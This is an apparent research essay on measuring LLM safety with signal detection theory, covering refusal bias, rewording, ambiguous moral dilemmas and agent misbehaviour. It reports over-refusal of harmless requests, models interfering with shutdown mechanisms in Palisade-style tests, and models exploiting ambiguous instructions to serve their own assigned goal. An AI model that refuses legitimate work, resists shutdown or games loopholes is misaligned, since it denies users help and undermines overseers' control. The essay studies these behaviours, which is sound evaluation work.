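The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. Discriminability, d', is 0 when the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The criterion, c, is negative when the model is biased towards refusing and positive when it is biased towards complying.

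Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones (invented figures). Then d' = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c = −(1.28 − 0.84) / 2 = −0.22. The table shows two ways a rewording might affect this model.

| Wording | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Reworded, criterion 0.30 higher | 84% | 13% | 2.12 | 0.08 |
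| Reworded, discriminability lower | 84% | 29% | 1.52 | −0.22 |

Testers who sent only harmful requests, and counted every response except a refusal as unsafe, would report the same loss of safety for both rewordings, a rise in the unsafe rate from 10% to 16%. But with the higher criterion, the model still tells harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. If half the requests were harmful, it would handle about 85% of them all correctly both before and after the rewording. With the lower discriminability, that figure would fall to 77%. A hospital might find the extra harmful responses unacceptable in both cases, but it would need a different remedy for each.

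Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item a "surprisingly common mistake". Someone who says "yes" to all 25 faces they saw earlier may have an excellent memory, or may say "yes" to every face. Harmful-request collections such as HarmBench have the same problem unless testers add harmless requests.

Adding harmless tasks and subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate isn't quite enough to separate a model's judgement from its readiness to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models matched sets of protein-design tasks that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. It scored each model by its hit rate (refusals of dangerous tasks) minus its false-alarm rate (refusals of harmless ones). Grok 4.20 had the best score, but ranking by refusal rate alone would have put it seventh. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65%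 lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dangerous targets.

However, Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this kind of score also depends on the criterion. If the model in the table kept its d' of 2.12 but its criterion fell to −1.5, it would refuse 99% of harmful requests and 67% of harmless ones. Its score would drop from 0.70 to 0.33. So if earlier versions of Opus already refused nearly all the dangerous tasks, greater readiness to refuse could alone explain the lower score.

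The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if apparent danger follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of request. Testers can't check this from refusals alone. They would need graded ratings of how dangerous each request seemed.

### What changes when the system prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) provide the most direct evidence on safety in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They varied the system prompt while keeping the users' requests the same. The prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt named only the priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the most detailed one also covered what the model should do when unsure.

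They calculated d' and c for 13 models under every combination. The table gives each factor's partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation that factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside.

| Factor | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Differences between models explained most of the variation in both measures. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* supports this with a different set of 21 models, in which needless refusals and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). If models differed only in their readiness to refuse, those that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones.

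The system prompt mostly affected the criterion, c. All 13 models were readier to refuse under the Refuse prompts (average c of 0.302) than under the Answer prompts (0.553). A model with the study's average d' of about 2.37 would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones under the Refuse prompts, compared with 74% and 4% under the Answer prompts. Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse but did not significantly change discriminability.

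The small figure for discriminability, 0.080, means that prompt families had little consistent effect on it, but they may still have changed it in individual models. The analysis assumes that a prompt family affects every model equally. If a family made one model better at telling requests apart and another worse, both changes would count as unexplained variation. Gupta and Tanwisuth did find that the direction of these differences varied between models.

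The evidence on frontier models is limited. Ten open-weight models received 850 requests under each system prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, of which only 8 were harmful, so one changed response would move a model's hit rate under one system prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The main finding doesn't depend on these three models, because the pattern was the same without them.

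Another problem is that the analysis counted clarifying questions and offers of safer help as not refusing. If a model asks why someone wants a dangerous recipe, its hit rate falls although it has done nothing unsafe. The Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4% (in figures that include a third benchmark), so this could have affected both d' and c. The labels were also uncertain. A human rater checked 105 responses, and the automated labels matched 18 of the 21 that the rater called refusals but only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help.

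These prompts set different priorities, which is their biggest limitation as a test of rewording. A model told to put safety first should become readier to refuse, so that change is not a fault. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three versions of each prompt with the same message in different words, but they pooled the results. Comparing d' and c across those versions would come much closer to measuring the effect of wording.

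### Evidence from rephrased questions

A study of AI agents comes closer to testing rewording alone, though its questions are about household physics. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule determined the right answer. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 said "yes" less often than the rule warranted. Nearly all the models they retested stayed reluctant under five rephrasings.

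Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In 4 of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers corrected for this preference. A yes-or-no safety test could therefore make a model seem cautious when it only prefers one word.

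In a small check, Weidener and colleagues tried four framings of the system prompt on 36 of their protein-design tasks. Results varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Anthropic models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. They didn't separate changes in discriminability from changes in criterion. They suspect that Anthropic's refusals come from the service through which people access the model rather than from the model's reasoning about each case, because the refusals seem to follow a few standard forms. If so, we can learn little about the models' own judgement from the stability of the Anthropic results.

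A change expected to affect only the criterion may also affect sensitivity. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature would shift only the criterion on factual questions, much as rewards and penalties do for people in experiments. Temperature changed both measures, partly because it also changed the answers that the model was assessing.

Zhou and colleagues found that rewording produced both new refusals of harmless prompts and new unsafe responses. This doesn't settle the matter either, because their results pool several rewordings. A uniform change in readiness to refuse would make refusals of harmless and harmful requests rise or fall together, but one wording may have increased that readiness while another reduced it.

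### A moved threshold or a changed impression

If rewording changes c but not d', the model's view of the requests may still have changed. Witt, Taylor and colleagues showed this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* by simulating the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrow-like tails make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The simulated observers called a line long if it seemed longer than 6 cm. The tails changed how long every line seemed, but the threshold stayed at 6 cm. Even so, c changed and d' didn't, as if the observers had adopted a new threshold.

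A frantic tone could affect a model in the same way. It might make every request look more dangerous to the model or lower the level of danger at which the model refuses, and the refusal rates could be identical in both cases. So when c changes and d' doesn't, testers can conclude that the model still separates harmful from harmless requests just as well, but not that it judges each request as it did before.

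*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, 2025) identified separate internal signals for how harmful a request is and whether to refuse it. Strengthening the refusal signal tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's assessment of harm, while strengthening the harmfulness signal could make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful. The paper concludes that the assessment is more robust to varied instructions than the decision to refuse. This fits the idea that prompts often change a model's readiness to refuse more than its judgement, but to test it, researchers would have to measure both signals before and after a rewording.

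*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several internal signals that lead to refusal. Strengthening any of them increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, though not always equally.

### Why undecided cases should move most

A shift in the criterion affects some requests much more than others, as the doubled odds did in the section on wording. If p is the probability that a model helps with a request, the odds of helping are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to their models' answers in which the log-odds of "yes" rise linearly with the evidence for acting. Moving the criterion changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever the evidence.

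Suppose a rewording adds one unit to the log-odds that the model helps with each request, which multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. For a request that the model helps with half the time, the odds rise from 1 to 2.72, so the chance of help rises to 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. For a request that it helps with 2% of the time, the odds rise from about 0.020 to 0.055, and the chance rises only to 5%.

| Chance of helping before | Chance after adding one unit | Change (points) |
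|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

A small shift in log-odds changes a probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times the shift. That factor is largest at 50%, at 0.25, and is only about 0.02 when p is 2%. The pattern is the same for shifts in z, where an increase of 0.30 would raise 50% to 62%, and 2% to 4%.

If models are undecided on ambiguous cases, rewording should change results there by more percentage points than on clear cases. Results from clear cases would also be a poor guide to results on ambiguous ones. Two models that help with 2% and 5% of clearly harmful requests look almost equally safe, but if they differ only by a constant shift, the first could help the worried mother from the first section 50% of the time and the second 73%.

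The prediction assumes that models are undecided where people disagree, which may be wrong. If a developer trained a model to refuse every request to read someone else's messages, the model might refuse in the mother's case 98% of the time whatever the wording, even though people would still find the case ambiguous. Conversely, trading on an illegal tip is a clear case, yet changing the company's name from Meridian Partners to WhiteStone raised Llama 3.3's rate by 34 points. The same shift (about 1.5 units of log-odds) would have raised a rate of 2% only to about 8%. Dong and colleagues also found that the cases close to the boundary under their rule weren't always the ones that divided the models. Models accepted actions that left a situation no better about as often as they accepted helpful ones.

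The argument also depends on the assumption that a rewording shifts all requests by a similar amount. Zhou and colleagues' results are evidence against this assumption and the similar one in PromptEval. Ambiguous requests might also shift more than clear ones because small details matter more when the evidence is balanced. Testers can check this by rewording clear and ambiguous cases in the same ways and comparing the changes in both log-odds and percentage points. If ambiguous cases change more only in percentage points, the fact that they start near 50% is enough to explain the difference.

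## How do results change when the safe choice is unclear?

If models are undecided where people disagree, the log-odds argument in the previous section implies that rewording will change more answers in ambiguous cases than in clear ones. Whether it does is a separate question from whether a model's behavior in clear cases predicts its behavior in ambiguous ones, and the evidence on the two differs. A hospital needs the first answer to decide how many wordings to try for each ambiguous case, and the second to decide whether it can skip ambiguous cases altogether.

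### What makes a case ambiguous

Some cases are ambiguous because the user's intent is unclear. Someone who asks for an email that resembles a phishing attempt may want to train office staff or steal from them. In other cases the intent is clear, but a fact about the user is missing. A few days of ibuprofen is fine for many people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease, which the user may not have mentioned.

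Values can also conflict when everyone knows the facts, for example if a terminally ill woman in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Sometimes norms vary between countries and even between neighbors, as with whether parents may let their fifteen-year-old have a glass of wine at dinner.

These problems need different remedies, so it matters which ones a test contains. One more message from the patient could settle the ibuprofen question. Asking about the phishing email helps less, because a thief can lie. No further fact would settle the dying woman's request. The case of the worried mother from the first section combines two of these problems, a story that the model can't check and a conflict of values.

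An ambiguous question can have a clear answer. For some questions in the social-bias test BBQ, the right answer is that it cannot be determined. If a passage mentions only that a grandfather and his grandson were booking a taxi by phone, and the question is which of them found the phone difficult, a model that names the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. Informed people agree about this, so for a tester it is a clear case. The hard cases are those where "it cannot be determined" is unavailable or doesn't help the person who has to act.

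### Clear and ambiguous dilemmas in six question forms

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made the original comparison between clear and ambiguous cases. It gave 28 models MoralChoice, a survey of 1,367 short scenarios. In the 687 clear scenarios, one action breaks a common moral rule and the other doesn't. For example, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate into them. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, there are reasons against both actions. Three annotators checked each clear scenario, and the researchers dropped any that the majority found ambiguous. Only the researchers reviewed the ambiguous scenarios, so some may be less ambiguous than labeled.

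Each scenario came in six forms, which combined three question types with both orders of the two actions. The model had to answer A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or say whether it preferred one action to the other. It answered every form several times at a temperature of 1.

The repeated answers make it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two models each agree to help the dying woman in half of all runs. One of them agrees half the time in every form. The other always agrees in three of the forms and never in the other three. Only the second is sensitive to how the question is put. Scherrer and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when a model always makes the same choice and 1 when it splits evenly between two:

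entropy of the average choice = average entropy within a form + divergence between forms

Both imaginary models have a total of 1, which is all entropy within a form for the first and all divergence between forms for the second.

In the clear scenarios, most models chose the accepted action with high probability. The exceptions were mainly six of the smallest models. Three of these contradicted themselves between forms, and the other three were unsure in every form. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, but seven, including GPT-4 and two Claude models, clearly favored one action, by about 80 to 20 on average.

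Models that contradicted themselves across forms on ambiguous scenarios did so about as much on clear ones, which counts against the idea that ambiguity increases sensitivity to wording.

The measure may understate the effect, though, because it gives less weight to changes near the middle of the scale. If a model's chance of choosing an action is 40% in one form and 60% in another, the divergence is 0.03. If the chances are 90% and 100%, the divergence is 0.05, although the change is half as large in percentage points. The study also doesn't show how rewording the dying woman's story would affect the results, because the six forms changed only how the model had to answer.

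### Do ambiguous cases react more to rewording?

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the same scenarios and reached the opposite conclusion, inferring that models become more susceptible to changes in the prompt when they are less certain of the answer. They gave nine models two of the question forms and counted how often the answers matched. The match rate ranged from 84.6% to 100% on clear scenarios and from 54.3% to 86.0% on ambiguous ones. GPT-4's rate fell from 99.1% to 82.9%, and the rate for Mistral-7B, a small model, fell from 98.4% to 54.3%.

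Part of the difference is a floor effect. A model that almost never chooses the wrong action can give very few answers that are wrong in one form and right in the other. Qwen-turbo chose the accepted action in 92.3% of clear scenarios. If that score is an average over the two forms, its answers had to match in at least 84.6% of scenarios. They matched in exactly 84.6%, so every mistake occurred in only one form. The match rate looks respectable even though the answers were as inconsistent as the score allowed.

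Some of the variation also arises because a model has no settled answer to a scenario. At the temperature of 0.5 that Li, Huang and colleagues used, such a model may answer differently when asked the same question again. Mistral-7B's 54.3% is close to what two unrelated sets of answers would produce. Without knowing how often its answers change when the same question is repeated, nobody can tell whether the new question form changed them or whether the model had no settled answers.

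*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), a study from Saarland University, compared dilemmas with non-dilemmas on a much larger scale. It generated 50,000 situations in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. In the non-dilemmas, the car can swerve and kill nobody. The prompts came in 16 forms, which differed in details such as the option labels, the punctuation between sections and whether the instruction ended as a question.

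| Model | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 forms | Non-dilemmas with the right answer in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6% | 64.5% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because a dilemma has no right answer and the researchers discarded responses that chose neither option. Still, every model was less consistent in dilemmas, and Oh and Demberg conclude that even the largest of the four can't reliably weigh several moral considerations at once.

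Requiring 16 identical answers may exaggerate the gap. A model that picked the same option in 88% of runs, whatever the wording, would give the same answer in all 16 forms only about 13% of the time, which is almost exactly Llama 3.1 70B's result. One form was also unusual because it listed option B before option A. In the non-dilemmas with lettered options, that form alone lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 98% to 79%.

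Mistral 7B changed 78% of its answers when the two situations swapped places. Random variation can't fully explain this, because it would change at most half of the answers. The model seems to have kept choosing the same label even though it now stood for the other situation. This kind of bias affects dilemmas most, because there is little else to decide the answer, but it is a fault in how the model handles lists of options rather than in how it interprets a situation.

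The researchers checked whether three versions of the prompt all produced the same answer, using sets of about 1,000 dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one respect. Llama 3.1 70B's answers differed in 16% of choices between people and pets and 22% of choices between more and fewer lives. When the groups differed only in gender, the figure was 70%, close to the 75% expected from guessing. The model was therefore most consistent on two questions where most people have a clear preference. But people also tend to favour the young over the old, and the model's answers to those dilemmas differed 59% of the time.

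All these models are at least two generations old. The best evidence on recent ones comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues' *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). They had models choose between a sure amount, from 5 to 15 tokens, and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble measures its attitude to risk. They rephrased the prompt in 37 ways without changing its information. In 31 other versions, they added a sentence that should not sway a settled preference, such as a remark that a financial adviser will review the answer.

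Across the middle 80% of variants, either kind of change moved the switching point by at most 0.004 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by about 0.9 tokens for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5's switching point also varied when the prompt stayed the same, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens. That alone would spread the middle 80% over about 0.8 tokens even if wording had no effect, so Opus 5 may simply be less consistent than the others.

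Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the three steady models calculate the average payoff of each option and choose the higher one, which gives the same result however the question is phrased. They then tried realistic scenarios in which models often turned down the gamble despite its higher average payoff. In three of these, a bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, and the switching point moved by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral towards risk. In three others, the bad outcome was just a lower number, and nothing in the prompt indicated whether to maximize the number or be careful. The switching point moved by 0.15 to 0.24 in those scenarios.

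Their tentative explanation is that a model is stable when the scenario lets it commit to one rule, and unstable when it has to choose between rules afresh each time. This is a better fit than anything in the older studies for the idea that ambiguity increases sensitivity to wording, but it rests on six scenarios that the researchers built for the purpose. In some scenarios, most of the change came from adding a sentence that gave the model the goal of maximizing the number. That sentence specifies which rule to follow, so it isn't a neutral rewording, and a sensible person would respond to it too.

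Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, refused so many of the questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In one scenario, an AI system chooses between a fixed, low share of decisions it may make without human review and a gamble on a larger share. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. The refusals appear to come from a safety filter, which gives no reasons, so they may reveal little about how the model weighs the choice, but they still leave the user without an answer.

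Models sometimes answer consistently even when people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and compared their answers with those of people in earlier experiments. Across 14 such choices, people went against the majority view 17.3% of the time, while the models departed from their own most common answer in 0.2% to 6.2% of responses. If a model gives the same answer 98% of the time to a question that divides people, an ordinary rewording is unlikely to change its answers much.

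### Does conduct in clear cases predict conduct in ambiguous ones?

The kidney study also compared unambiguous choices, in which one patient is better placed in every respect, with controversial ones, in which considerations conflict. More than 90% of people typically agreed on the unambiguous choices, and the models agreed with them. In several of the controversial choices, most of the models preferred the patient most people did not choose, a disagreement that the unambiguous results gave no sign of. For example, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

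MoralChoice shows that models can also disagree with one another in ambiguous scenarios. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 largely agreed, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. Their correlations with a group of mostly open-source models were 0.28 or lower, although most models in both groups had chosen the accepted action in clear scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the first four models agree because they were trained on human preferences. A model's choices in the clear scenarios did not show what it would do in an ambiguous one, such as that of the dying woman.

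The scores that Li, Huang and colleagues published are only weak evidence that doing well on clear scenarios predicts doing well on ambiguous ones. Across the nine models, the two sets of scores correlate strongly (r = 0.87), but mostly because of two weak models, Qwen-turbo and Llama 3 8B. Among the other seven, the correlation is 0.36, which is compatible with no relationship in so small a sample. The marking is also questionable, because it compares answers to the ambiguous scenarios with a "commonsense" answer, while MoralChoice, the source of these scenarios, describes neither action in them as clearly preferable. In one, a driver has hit a deer and can either leave it injured on the road or kill it to end its pain.

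The narrow range of scores is part of the problem. When seven models all score between 97.8% and 100% on clear cases, those scores barely distinguish the models, so they can't predict much. The correlation might be higher if the clear cases were hard enough that models got some wrong. Clear-case scores do seem to identify a model that is weak everywhere, but a hospital choosing between two leading chatbots has usually ruled out such models already.

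Choices in simple gambles were also a poor guide to choices in other scenarios. When Opus 5 played for tokens on its own behalf, it was close to neutral towards risk, like GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the scenario about decisions without human review, it often chose a guaranteed level of autonomy that was much lower than the gamble's average. In one response, it said that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. The other two models generally calculated the gamble's average and took the gamble when that was higher than the sure option. Reasonable people could disagree about which approach is right for a system that manages crop trials, but many developers would want Opus 5's approach in a system that decides how closely humans should supervise it.

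### When the judge knows something the model doesn't

Missing facts about the user can change a safety score even when the model's response stays the same. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected responses from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. A judge model rated each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for one with a specific profile. People who had worked in health care or finance wrote the profiles. These covered 14 facts, such as income and health, and represented three levels of vulnerability.

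Without a user profile, the judge rated the responses at about 5, or safe. For users with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed the same or rose slightly. For highly vulnerable users, they fell to about 3, or somewhat unsafe, in both domains and for all three models. A benchmark that never specifies the user is in effect testing advice to someone with few problems.

To test whether the gap closes when users explain their circumstances, the researchers added one, three or five facts to the prompts and collected new responses. In one version they added the facts users said they would be most likely to mention, and in another the facts professionals considered most relevant. Neither version fully closed the gap, so a hospital can't count on patients to resolve the ambiguity.

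The size of the drop is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts. A judge given the profile of an isolated patient with a chronic illness and large debts might mark down almost any response. Testers could check for this by having clinicians write the best possible response for each profile and seeing whether the judge scores it well.

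Zhang's results on copyright requests suggest that judges could also distort comparisons between clear and ambiguous cases. If testers reworded ambiguous prompts and had a judge label the responses, some of the apparent sensitivity to wording could come from the judge's labeling. MoralChoice, the Saarland experiment and the kidney study avoid this by recording which option the model chose.

### Scoring a case that has no agreed answer

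One approach is to compare the model's choices with the distribution of human judgements. If 60% of a panel would help the worried mother and a model helps her in 95% of runs, the two differ by 35 percentage points. This avoids treating the 60% majority view as the right answer. However, a panel can be prejudiced or unrepresentative, and the kidney data come mainly from Western, educated populations. Some critics also argue that it is unfair to expect one model to vary as much as a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single system may answer the same kind of question many times, so people are affected by its overall pattern of answers.

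That reply is convincing about the harm of deciding every contested case the same way, but matching the panel's split is a less convincing target for the model. A chatbot that did so by helping six mothers in ten, more or less at random, would treat identical families differently for no reason. The model would do better to tell each mother that people disagree and why, but a score based only on choices does not reward that.

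Training on human answers doesn't remove the difficulty. In the kidney study, most models almost never took the option to flip a coin, even when it was reworded as "I need more information." After training on 3,960 human decisions, smaller models were undecided roughly as often as people were, but mostly in different cases. More than 60% of their undecided answers came where the person in the data had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided.

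Consistency is easier to measure because it needs no panel or answer key. A model that would help the mother on Monday and refuse her on Tuesday has a fault whichever answer is right. But a model can also be consistent because it ignores the scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues found that when GPT models chose the option with the higher average payoff, the share of explanations that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% in an older version to 93% in a newer one. A response habit can also look like a moral preference. An earlier study of the self-driving dilemmas reported moral preferences in Llama 2 7B, but Oh and Demberg traced them to an unbalanced design. The model mostly chose "Case 1", which happened to contain certain kinds of victim more often. Consistency is therefore informative only if the test also includes changes that should alter the answer, such as the patient's kidney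 disease.

Testers can instead give credit for asking a question. This suits the ibuprofen case, where a pharmacist would do the same. It suits the dying woman's request badly, because the model could keep asking questions without resolving the conflict. Crediting every question would also reward a chatbot that never answers, and a frightened patient may give up. The test also has to allow models to respond without choosing an answer. MoralChoice told some models not to reply that they couldn't answer moral questions. The Saarland researchers excluded Llama 2 13B because it usually said it could not choose, though they thought that was a good response.

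The remaining option is to write down a policy and score the model against it. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on the products that support the family, while farmers and relatives resist the safer alternative. The tested model answers in its own words, and two judge models match the answer to one or more of four prepared options. Each option has a fixed list of about 13 points, on matters such as consequences, responsibility and feasibility, and the judges check how many the answer covers. An answer that covers 9 of 13 would score 69 before any weighting of the options.

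Anyone can read a written policy and object to an item, which makes disagreements visible. But the score measures agreement with the people who wrote the policy, and a different committee would produce a different ranking. Counting points probably also favours long answers that mention everything over short ones that give good advice. This method may still be the most practical one for a hospital that writes its own policy, because the hospital needs to know what its staff should do when a parent asks about a teenager, not what people in general think about teenagers' privacy.

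### A study that crosses wording with ambiguity

Existing studies mostly compare a set of clear cases with a separate set of ambiguous ones, so the two sets differ in many ways besides ambiguity. A better design would start from, say, 100 situations and write three versions of each that differ in a single fact. For example, someone wants to read another person's messages, and that person is an adult partner, a fourteen-year-old whom a stranger has contacted, or a fourteen-year-old about whom the parent has only a vague worry. At least 50 people would judge what the model should do in each version, and the analysis would use the share who chose each answer instead of a label such as "ambiguous".

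Every version would then go through the same five wordings, with ten runs of each, giving 15,000 responses per model. The panel should also see the reworded prompts, because a detail that makes no difference in a clear case can make a balanced case favor one answer. The judge would record only what the model did (helped, declined, asked a question or offered something else), so the results would depend less on how the judge rates safety.

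The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity itself increases sensitivity to wording | Larger in ambiguous cases | Larger in ambiguous cases |
| Models only start closer to 50% in ambiguous cases | Larger in ambiguous cases | About the same |
| Models are undecided, and wording has no effect | No more than between identical prompts | No more than between identical prompts |

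Testers need more data to detect the same shift in log-odds in clear cases than in ambiguous ones. For the one-unit shift from the previous section, they need about 65 independent responses in each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% to 73% in an ambiguous case, but about 500 to detect the rise from 2% to 5% in a clear one. Researchers who use modest samples of equal size could easily find an effect in ambiguous cases, miss the same effect in clear ones, and report that ambiguity was the cause.

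The same data could show whether results on clear cases predict results on ambiguous ones, but only with many models and with clear cases hard enough that each model fails some of them. Even with 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73. The researchers should calculate the correlation separately for unknown intent, missing facts, conflicting values and differing norms, since a model that asks sensible questions about a patient's kidneys may still respond poorly to the dying woman's child.

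## Do agents that misbehave in one scenario have a stable tendency to do so?

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. If an agent misbehaves in a test because of a motive, such as avoiding being switched off, that motive should also affect its choices wherever a similar opportunity arises. But the misbehavior may instead depend on details of the scenario. In the insider-trading study, one model's decision depended heavily on the name of a company, and an agent's scenario has many more details that could have the same effect.

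### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave models a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that the computer would soon shut down. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on. In the first experiments, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and it interfered in 79 of 100 runs.

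The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. Their behavior depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow it, and on where that instruction appeared. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which is odd, because OpenAI, for one, trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users'. Some models interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

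Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation, which is that the instructions were ambiguous. The prompt told the model to solve the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without saying which took priority. Google DeepMind built a similar scenario and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
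|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The 93% in the first row is Gemini's rate of non-compliance, which the researchers defined to include saving its work or looking around first, as well as sabotaging the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions.

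The last row is probably the best evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its own continued operation should resist just as much after it has finished the maths. The clarified instructions are weaker evidence because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, a firm order could override a real but mild preference. The new prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, thinking that this was how to comply. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearing up a misunderstanding about procedure.

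However, clear instructions did not always work. One of Palisade's early prompts gave allowing the shutdown priority over any other instruction, and some OpenAI models still resisted. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own scenario, they worked less well than the company's own prompts. Google DeepMind sees this as further evidence that small differences in instructions matter. But the result also weakens the explanation that models resist because their instructions are ambiguous, since a person would find either set of prompts clear.

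Commenters on the post objected that the cause matters less than Google DeepMind suggests. They argued that people worried about shutdown resistance because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, and an agent that resists so it can finish maths problems fits that worry even if it has no wish to survive. An extra sentence in the prompt can fix one scenario, but developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers answered that a goal confined to the current task is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task, because developers can state its limits in plain language.

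That disagreement is partly about which tendency is meant. Google DeepMind's results are good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't protecting itself, but the model could still have a stable tendency to finish assigned tasks. That tendency would lead it to resist whenever a shutdown interrupts its work and nobody has told it whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown matters more.

### Ambiguous instructions that the model understands

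In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of their gold rings as possible but to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of the rings. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials of this kind. When asked separately, it correctly said every time that the user wanted more than one. It apparently understood the ambiguous request but chose the reading that suited its assigned goal.

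Llama's behaviour hardly changed with the number of objects it had (from 10 to 10,000) or their price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually gave more than one object. Choi and colleagues also tested tax laws and game rules that could be read in two ways. To catch models that simply preferred one reading, they paired each case with another in which the payoffs were swapped. In these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B exploited the ambiguity more than the other models. A tester who varied only the number and price of objects would miss this, and might conclude that Llama had a firm tendency to exploit loopholes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

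So a model's behaviour can be stable when the details of a scenario change and still not reliably predict what it will do in another scenario. These are old models, and they were pursuing a goal from the system prompt, so the exploitation was also a way of following instructions. The same could be true of Palisade's maths problems, which the models had also been told to complete.

### A rate of 59% that one missing tool cut to 7%

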